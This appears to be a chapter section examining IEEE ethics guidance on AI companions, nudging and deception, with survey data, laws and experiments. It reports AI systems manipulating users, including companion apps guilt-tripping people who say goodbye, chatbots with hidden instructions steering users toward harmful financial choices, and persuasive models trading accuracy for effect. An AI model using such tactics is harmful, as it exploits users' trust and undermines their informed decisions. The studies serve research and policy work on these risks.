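The survey also covered friendship. According to Bangor University's *New report shines a light on how teenagers are using AI companions* (2026), 67% of respondents said companions were not affecting their human friendships, 26% said companions were helping them make more friends, and 7% said AI was replacing some of their friendships. McStay describes the 7% as "withdrawing into these relationships", which goes further than their answer, because a teenager can replace some friendships with AI and still keep others.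 The 7% amounts to about 70 respondents, or roughly one in eighteen of all the teenagers screened.

None of these figures can establish cause. The survey collected answers only once, left out non-users and relied on teenagers' own views of how the chatbot had affected their social lives. Someone growing apart from friends may not notice it, or may have turned to the chatbot because they had already lost those friends.

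Experiments give stronger evidence about causation. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2025) reports that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. The companion continued to reduce loneliness in a week-long study. This is good evidence of short-term relief, but it doesn't show whether people who feel better after each chat will see fewer friends a year later.

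Fang and colleagues (2025), from MIT and OpenAI, describe a longer trial in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks, by text or with one of two styles of voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. The heaviest users tended to be lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable. But participants chose how much to use it, so lonely people may simply have talked to it more. Every group had a chatbot, so the trial could not show whether having one isolates people. Testing that would require giving companions to some people and not to others for many months, and measuring both how they feel and how many friends they have.

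### Does disclosure change attachment?

With its disclosure rule, the committee seems to assume that people will keep a sensible distance from a companion if they know it is artificial. People have had reason to doubt this since the 1960s, when the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a therapist. His secretary had watched him build it, yet she asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

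The UK survey supports the same conclusion. Bangor University reports that 77% of the teenagers said AI companions cannot feel, and that 52% had confided in one about something important or serious. Those shares add up to 129%, so at least 29% of respondents must be in both groups. The survey also found that 32% found conversations with AI more satisfying than conversations with friends. A notice that the machine has no feelings would repeat what most of these users already believe. It would not address the belief, held by 56%, that AI companions can think or understand.

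More disclosure might strengthen a user's bond with a companion system. Fabes and colleagues cite research in which being open about how companions work improved users' perceptions of them. People may trust a product more because its makers are frank about it.

The chapter's rule can also fail to inform the user. When a care home buys a robot, the manager reads the documentation, but the resident who talks to the robot every day probably does not. New York and California instead require disclosure during the conversation. New York's companion law, as enacted in 2025, requires a notice when a conversation begins and at least every three hours if it continues. McStay describes the notice as a reminder that the user is talking to a program that cannot feel human emotion. California's SB 243 requires reminders at the same interval for users the operator knows to be minors, telling them that the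 chatbot is not human and that they should take a break.

These laws reach the person who forms the attachment, but they allow a long interval between reminders. Someone who talks to a companion for twenty minutes every night would see New York's opening notice but never a three-hour reminder. Reminders during use would also conflict with the chapter's therapy exception, if that exception lets a system hide that it is a machine. According to Emotional AI Lab's *The first ethical standard for AI companions*, New York has also moved to bar companion bots for minors, which would make the wording of any notice to them irrelevant.

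### The IEEE standard for AI partners

In February 2026, IEEE approved IEEE 7014.1-2026, a recommended practice that extends IEEE 7014-2024 and covers general-purpose AI that companies market as companions, assistants, co-pilots and the like (IEEE, 2026). IEEE names *Ethically Aligned Design* as the founding document of the programme that includes both standards. McStay, who had commented on version 2 of the chapter, chaired the working group of around 70 people, and so is promoting the group's own work when urging regulators to adopt the recommended practice.

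The standard depends on a distinction between weak and strong empathy. As McStay explains, weak empathy means sensing, profiling and responding to a person's emotional state without felt experience. Strong empathy adds feeling, solidarity and felt responsibility. A chatbot that detects frightened wording and replies gently has weak empathy, while a nurse who notices the same fear, is moved by it and feels bound to help has strong empathy. Emulated empathy is weak empathy that looks strong, and the standard treats the blurring of the two as the central harm. This position assumes that current systems feel nothing, which the chapter's argument about suffering did not establish.

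This approach is useful because it describes a design feature rather than a type of app, so it applies to ChatGPT when a teenager uses it as a confidant as well as to products sold as girlfriends. *Ethical and Legal complexities of regulating companion chatbots* similarly argues for looking beyond emotion recognition, because chatbots that perform care and invite users to confide in them can both support and undermine users' autonomy.

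The 29 recommendations cover subjects such as flattery, exploitative design, emotional dependency, the protection of children and "ghostbots", which imitate the dead. Among the remedies, developers should:

- explain weak empathy to users when they start, and repeat the explanation during long sessions;
- label replies that simulate support;
- look for early signs of dependency;
- steer distressed users towards human help.

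The last two go well beyond the chapter's notice, because they do not rely on users to read a warning and draw the right conclusion. But a company must analyse how often and how intimately someone talks to its product to detect dependency, which creates more of the sensitive data it is also supposed to protect under the standard. A company that succeeds in reducing dependency may also lose some of its most loyal customers.

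Standard 7014.1 also has a section on sex, which covers consent, age verification, the misuse of deepfakes and the normalising of harm. The last two resemble version 2's recommendations on personal imagery and abusive sexual practices. However, the standard covers general-purpose AI, so it does not replace the chapter's dropped guidance on physical sex robots.

*Emulated Empathy* (McStay, 2025) argued for combining voluntary rules like these with regulation. McStay now concedes that the standard will have little effect until regulators refer to it in their own codes and guidance.

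### The UK plan for under-18s

The UK government has focused on sexual content. In June 2026, it announced in *Social media to be banned for under 16s* a minimum age of 18 for "romantic companion" chatbots and restrictions on "similar intimate functionalities" elsewhere. The fuller plan, in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Growing up in the online world* (2026), is narrower than that last phrase suggests. It would bar under-18s from chatbots whose primary purpose is to provide sexual relationships. They could still use general chatbots, but users would have to prove they are over 18 to reach features that enable sexually explicit interaction.

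In July the UK government added mandatory breaks from AI chatbots for under-18s (MLex, *AI chatbots face mandatory breaks for UK users under 18*, 2026). The government's *Fact sheet* (2026) says ministers will lay the first regulations in the wider online safety package before the end of the year, with changes due in spring 2027.

McStay objects that the plan misses most of what teenagers do with chatbots, because only about 5% cite romance or sex as a reason for using them. Reinecke, Lyreskog and colleagues, in *The UK plans to ban romantic AI chatbots for under-18s*, welcome the government's attention to AI's risks but say that young people have bigger worries about AI.

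The 5% figure is weaker evidence against the plan than it looks, because it covers only why teenagers open a chatbot, not what the chatbot then does. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology describes, based on calls to a children's helpline, a 13-year-old girl whose AI characters sometimes became "quite sexual". She might well have given entertainment as her reason for using the app. An age check could protect her from sexual content, but it would not help a boy who confides in ChatGPT instead of his friends. The department accepts that personas which mimic empathy may encourage unhealthy attachment, and says it is still examining which features create the greatest risks.

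Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, has already imposed a broader restriction than the government proposes. Robb notes that it barred minors from open-ended chat in November 2025, after lawsuits alleging links to teenage suicides. If OpenAI did the same with ChatGPT, it would prevent some attachments, but it would also cut off teenagers who seek advice there that they feel unable to ask anyone else for.

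## Nudging, manipulation and deception

People who trust a machine are easier to influence, whether the goal is to get them to take a walk or renew a subscription. In the chapter's section on manipulation, nudging and deception, the committee mostly relies on consent to address this problem, but in 2019 it dropped the consent requirement for deception.

### The definitions

In version 2, IEEE's committee defined emotional manipulation as influence intended to seize control and power "at the person's expense". The First Edition drops that phrase and defines manipulation as influence by which one person or group intends to control or modify the actions of another. Under this definition, a doctor who advises a patient to stop smoking is manipulating the patient.

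The older definition has the opposite fault of excluding some manipulation. Suppose a robot sobs whenever its diabetic owner reaches for a cake. The owner's health improves, so the sobbing is not at the owner's expense and does not count as manipulation. Cass Sunstein's *The Ethics of Influence*, which the committee added to its reading list in 2019, offers a better test. It defines influence as manipulative when it does not sufficiently engage a person's capacity to reflect and deliberate. By this test, the robot's sobbing is manipulative but the doctor's advice is not.

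The committee also uses the word "nudge" loosely. It credits Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler with using it for "subtly modifying behavior", but their definition in *Nudge* (2008) is narrower. A nudge must leave every option open, change behaviour predictably, leave economic incentives much as they were, and be easy and cheap to avoid. They count putting fruit at eye level as a nudge, but not banning junk food. A nudge doesn't have to be subtle, since a plain calorie label can be one. A hidden cancellation fee might be subtle, but it isn't a nudge by their definition because it changes incentives.

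Thaler and Sunstein's definition of a nudge is also somewhat hard to apply to companions. A user can close an app at any time for free, but may find it painful to ignore a companion that begs them to stay. Whether such a plea is "easy to avoid", as the definition requires, depends on how attached the user is.

### The rules for nudging

In 2017, the committee wanted users to be able to tell a nudge towards healthy eating from one that exploits an imbalance of power, for example to sell something. The 2019 text applies the same rules to beneficial and commercial nudges. Both need explicit opt-in consent and must not become coercive, and users should be able to check the facts behind a nudge before they accept or reject it.

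If an insurer gave its customers a home robot that encouraged them to walk, the 2019 rules would require the robot to get its owner's agreement before it started. The robot would also keep a log of how, why and by whom the owner was nudged. One entry might show that the robot mentioned the owner's granddaughter because appeals to health had failed, and that the insurer had set the target. Few owners would read the log, but a relative or a regulator might. IEEE's First Edition requires the chain of accountability to include human agents, so the insurer could not simply blame the software.

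The log is also a problem because it shows which appeals work on someone, and therefore their weak points. The 2019 opt-in rule covers data on how people respond to nudges, so the owner has to agree to the log as well as the nudges. The committee does not say what happens if she agrees to the nudges but refuses the log.

Both versions call for extra protection for children and others who cannot give informed consent. The 2019 version specifies protection against "unwanted" nudging but leaves open whose wishes count. A parent, for example, may welcome nudges that a child resents. That version also calls for nudging systems to be able to distinguish adults from children, which requires collecting some evidence of age from everybody.

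In the 2019 text, the permits are meant to help users understand the nudges in their lives. The committee does not propose banning unlicensed systems.

The committee does not discuss how its opt-in rule limits the reach of nudges. Many nudges work because they reach people who do nothing, as when an employer enrols staff in a pension unless they object, but an opt-in nudge reaches only those who sign up. This matters most when a government uses robots to encourage charitable giving, the case the committee finds most controversial, because the people who opt in may already be generous. For such nudges, the committee also asks for openness about who is meant to benefit and whether the system will use deception or manipulation.

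### The rules for deception

The committee gives search and rescue, elder care and child care as settings in which deception might be necessary. Its conditions changed as follows.

| Condition | Version 2 (2017) | First Edition (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Deception benefits the person deceived | In general, "is acceptable" | In general, "may be acceptable" |
| Designer gives a reasonable justification | Must | Must |
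| Outside body approves the justification | Must | Should |
| User opts in | Must | No such rule |
| User knows when the system may deceive | Must | No such rule |

The benefit condition contrasts benefit to the person deceived with benefit to "the agent itself". A robot presumably gains nothing from a lie, so the more important contrast is with benefit to the company or institution behind it. A lie that calms a care home resident also saves staff time, and the committee does not say whether a lie with both effects is acceptable.

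Suppose a woman with dementia refuses to take her heart tablets until her husband, who died years ago, comes home. Her care robot tells her that he is on his way and hopes she has taken them, so she takes them. The lie probably meets the benefit condition in both versions, and both require a justification and outside approval. If the robot composes its own sentences, the designer and the outside body can review a policy on comforting lies about medicine in advance, but not this particular lie.

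Version 2 would also require her opt-in, which the 2019 deception rules do not. The robot could go ahead if she had agreed, while she was still able to, that a carer or machine could mislead her about such things to keep her well. If nobody had asked her, it could not go ahead unless a relative could opt in for her, and the committee does not address whether a relative could.

But the lie is also meant to change her behaviour, so it is arguably a nudge and certainly manipulation under the 2019 definition. Although the committee removed the consent requirement from one rule, the nudging rules still require explicit consent, and the section on caring systems still forbids explicit psychological manipulation without it.

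Human carers routinely tell such lies. In a 2006 study by Ian James and colleagues, about 96% of the 112 care staff surveyed said they had lied to people with dementia. A robot forbidden to lie would therefore have to meet a stricter standard than most human carers do, although the fact that carers lie does not make it right.

### Can anyone consent to a lie?

The 2019 text refers to the "non-consensual nature of deception", which may be why the committee dropped the opt-in. The phrase is accurate for a particular lie, because the lie will not work if the robot first asks the woman whether it may falsely say that her husband is coming.

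The bioethicists David Wendler and Franklin Miller proposed that researchers who need to mislead volunteers should warn them beforehand without revealing the details, which they called authorised deception. Andrea Martin and Joel Katz tested this in a 2010 experiment on pain, in which volunteers who had been warned showed as large a placebo effect as those who had not. People can therefore consent to the practice of deception, within limits, and still be deceived. Version 2 asked for roughly this, since it required openness about the context in which a system may deceive, not about each falsehood.

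For someone with dementia, the agreement would have to come early and set clear limits, for example by covering medicine but not money. The person may later forget the agreement and then be unable to withdraw it. In 2011 interviews by Anna Day and colleagues, people with dementia tended to accept lies told in their best interests. Because a small interview study can't establish what any one person would want, there is good reason to ask each person.

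Manipulation raises a different difficulty because it can work even when the target recognizes it. The diabetic owner may know that the sobs come from a speaker and still put down the cake. The owner can therefore consent to that specific tactic. But a companion could use affection to get that consent or have it renewed. Opting in protects people better if they do it before they become attached, and if they give their consent to someone other than the machine.

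### Is simulated care a deception?

A robot that never says anything false may still mislead people by seeming to care. The committee's rules do not settle whether this counts as deception.

Jason Borenstein and Ronald Arkin, who both sat on the committee, gave the most favourable account of benevolent influence in *Robotic Nudges* (2016). Drawing on John Rawls's theory of justice, they considered whether companion robots might encourage their users to be more just. A robot could, for example, praise a child who shares a toy. They thought good ends could justify some of this influence, but they did not think it acceptable merely because designers already use it everywhere. Somebody must then decide which ends are good, and people disagree about justice far more than about whether patients should take their heart medication.

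Both reading lists include work by Amanda Sharkey and Noel Sharkey on robots for children and the elderly. In *We Need to Talk About Deception in Social Robotics!* (2021), they focused on the person deceived and argued that a robot can create false beliefs even if nobody intends it to. They consider this wrong when it causes harm, such as when a family trusts a robot to look after a child because it appears to understand the child. On this view, the committee's question about who the deception is for matters less than what the deception leads people to do.

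The philosopher John Danaher separates three cases in *Robot Betrayal* (2020). A robot may mislead people about the outside world, as in the lie about the husband. It may appear to have a feeling or ability that it lacks. Or it may hide an ability that it has, as when it turns its head away while another camera keeps recording. Danaher argues that the appearance of feeling is not best seen as deception, because behaviour is also our main evidence of what other people feel. He reserves the strongest condemnation for hidden abilities, which he calls betrayal. His argument about apparent feeling is weaker for commercial companions, because a company can write the affectionate behaviour and switch it off the next day, which gives users a reason to doubt that it is evidence of feeling.

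Mark Coeckelbergh, also a philosopher, prefers to describe such technology as a performance. In a 2018 article he compared it to stage magic, in which the magician and the audience create the illusion together. The comparison fits an adult who plays along with a robot seal quite well, but not a person with dementia who does not know it is a performance.

Andres Rosero and colleagues (2024) used Danaher's three types of deception in an experiment with 498 people. Participants were most accepting of a robot that lied to a woman with Alzheimer's disease about her dead husband to spare her pain. They were less accepting of a robot that pretended to feel pain, and they disapproved most of a cleaning robot that secretly filmed. Their answers fit Danaher's view that hiding an ability is worst, but not the view that false signs of feeling are harmless. The participants were judging written scenarios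 and were not being deceived themselves.

### Does influence survive disclosure?

The committee relies heavily on telling people that a machine is influencing them. Calboli (2022) explains that scholars want nudges to be transparent in order to protect people's autonomy in making decisions. Transparency can do this only if knowing about a nudge helps people resist it.

Experiments on defaults suggest that telling people about a nudge often does not stop it from influencing them. George Loewenstein and colleagues (2015) had people complete a hypothetical advance directive, which records the treatment someone would want if they were too ill to say. One option was already selected. Some participants learned about the default before choosing, and others learned afterwards and could revise their answers, but the default still influenced both groups. Hendrik Bruns and colleagues (2018) found much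 the same when they set a default contribution to reducing carbon emissions and told people about its influence, its purpose or both.

These results help Borenstein and Arkin's case, because they mean that a nudge can still do good when it is disclosed. They also suggest that disclosure won't protect people from a harmful nudge. Mary Steffel and colleagues (2016) found that people judged disclosed defaults to be fairer but followed them just as much. Asking people to think through their own preferences weakened the defaults' effect, which suggests that a nudging system should ask users what they want before it makes a suggestion.

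Researchers disagree about how much nudges influence behaviour. Stephanie Mertens and colleagues (2022) combined more than 200 studies and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. If that is right, the average nudged person does more of the encouraged behaviour than about 67% of people who were not nudged. Maximilian Maier and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data, allowing for journals' tendency to publish positive results, and the estimate fell to 0.04, which lowers the 67% to about 52%. They noted that effects varied widely, so some nudges may work well while many do nothing.

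Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos (2022) avoided much of this problem by obtaining all the trials run by two large American nudge units, 126 trials covering 23 million people. These nudges raised participation by 1.4 percentage points on average, compared with 8.7 points in a sample of published academic studies. So the typical government letter or reminder probably has a small but real effect. But such nudges are mostly the same for everyone, and a machine that learns which appeals work on each person could have a larger effect.

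### How chatbots influence people

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, describes less benign tactics. It analysed 1,200 farewells on widely downloaded companion apps. The apps answered about 37% of these farewells with an emotional tactic, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, kept people talking. The tactics also made participants more likely to feel manipulated and to say they would leave the app, though some who noticed the manipulation evidently still replied.

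Sahand Sabour and colleagues (2025) studied decisions that could harm people more than sending a few extra messages. They randomly assigned 233 participants to a helpful chatbot or to one of two chatbots with hidden instructions to steer them towards a harmful option. In financial decisions, about 60% of those with a manipulative chatbot moved towards harmful options, compared with 36% of those with the helpful one. In emotional decisions, such as how to handle a conflict, the figures were about 42% and 13%. The manipulative chatbot that was given a list of psychological tactics was no better at steering people than the one given only the hidden goal. The decisions were hypothetical, so people might be more careful with their own money.

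Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) tested whether disclosing that AI wrote a message makes it less persuasive. They showed 1,601 Americans AI-written policy arguments that were labelled as the work of AI, labelled as the work of a human expert, or left unlabelled. The labels made no significant difference to how far the arguments changed people's minds. But a label that identifies the author doesn't disclose the author's aims. In the Sabour experiment, telling participants that the chatbot was working for a seller might have helped more than telling them it was a chatbot.

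Persuasion can also become deceptive without appealing to emotion. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in the UK. Models were most persuasive when they filled their replies with factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The committee recommends that users check the facts behind a nudge, but replies like these would give them many claims to check.

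*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reports experiments on finance, health and public policy with 10,101 people in the UK, the United States and India. How often the model used manipulative tactics did not reliably predict how much it changed people's beliefs or behaviour. An inspector who counts the manipulative tactics in a nudging system's logs could therefore miss the conversations that influenced people most.

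### The unfinished nudging standard

IEEE authorised a standard on nudging, P7008, in June 2017, six months before version 2 of the chapter appeared. The authorisation, *Standard for Ethically Driven Nudging for Robotic, Intelligent and Autonomous Systems* (2017), names Laurence Devillers, a member of the chapter's committee, as chair of the working group. It defines nudges as "overt or hidden suggestions or manipulations" designed to influence a user's behaviour or emotions, a definition far from Thaler and Sunstein's. The group was to classify typical nudges and finish its work by August 2019.

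The standard is still a draft more than seven years after that date. IEEE (2025) extended the project to 31 December 2026. The standards that IEEE (2026) approved between June and September do not include it, and IEEE's *21-Sep-2026 NesCom Agenda* (2026) lists no request to extend, modify or withdraw it. The emulated empathy standard began two years after this one and came out in 2024, and its extension followed in June 2026, according to a listing for IEEE's *Recommended Practice for Ethical Considerations of Emulated Empathy* (2026).

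IEEE's *Draft Standard for Ethically Driven Nudging for Robotic, Intelligent and Autonomous Systems* no longer includes a classification in its scope. It gives organisations processes for design, monitoring and evaluation, and requires them to show in documents that they have taken adequate steps to prevent harm. A call for members, IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *Wanted*, describes systems that choose whom to nudge, adapt their methods to each person and learn from the results. A list of typical nudges would soon be out of date for such systems, which may be why the group moved away from one.

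*Nudging Using Autonomous Agents* (Nallur, Renaud and Gudkov, 2024) also proposes a procedure, in which developers work through questions about a system's risks instead of applying one norm to every situation. This suits a technology that behaves differently with each user. But a company can complete every step and still sell a robot that manipulates people, unless the process includes measuring how the robot affects them.

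ISO may publish a standard on nudging before IEEE does. Its draft international standard ISO/IEC 25029, *Artificial intelligence — AI-enhanced nudging*, gives guidelines and requirements for designing such nudges responsibly. In Germany, public consultation on the draft ran until 7 September 2026, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

### The European ban on harmful manipulation

The EU's AI Act has prohibited some manipulation since 2 February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The ban covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique materially distorts behaviour, or is meant to, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably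 likely to cause significant harm. A related ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation.

The Act requires harm, which the committee removed from its definition of manipulation in 2019, so it does not treat a doctor's advice as manipulation. It also covers systems that have a manipulative effect even if they were not designed to manipulate. But the harm must be significant, which excludes much of what the committee wanted to control. An AI companion that keeps an adult chatting for ten more minutes by making them feel guilty for saying goodnight probably does not break the law. It might if it did this every night to a lonely teenager who stopped sleeping as a result.

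Under the European ban, a company could not defend a seriously harmful system by pointing out that users had opted in to manipulation. The committee's rule for intimate systems seems to allow that defence. The European approach is safer for serious harms, because disclosure protected people poorly in the experiments.

The robot that lies about the husband is probably legal under the Act, because the tablets help the woman. The Act's preamble also says that the bans should not affect lawful medical treatment that meets medical standards, and it mentions explicit consent from patients or their legal representatives. Version 2 left open whether someone else could agree on the woman's behalf, and the preamble allows it.
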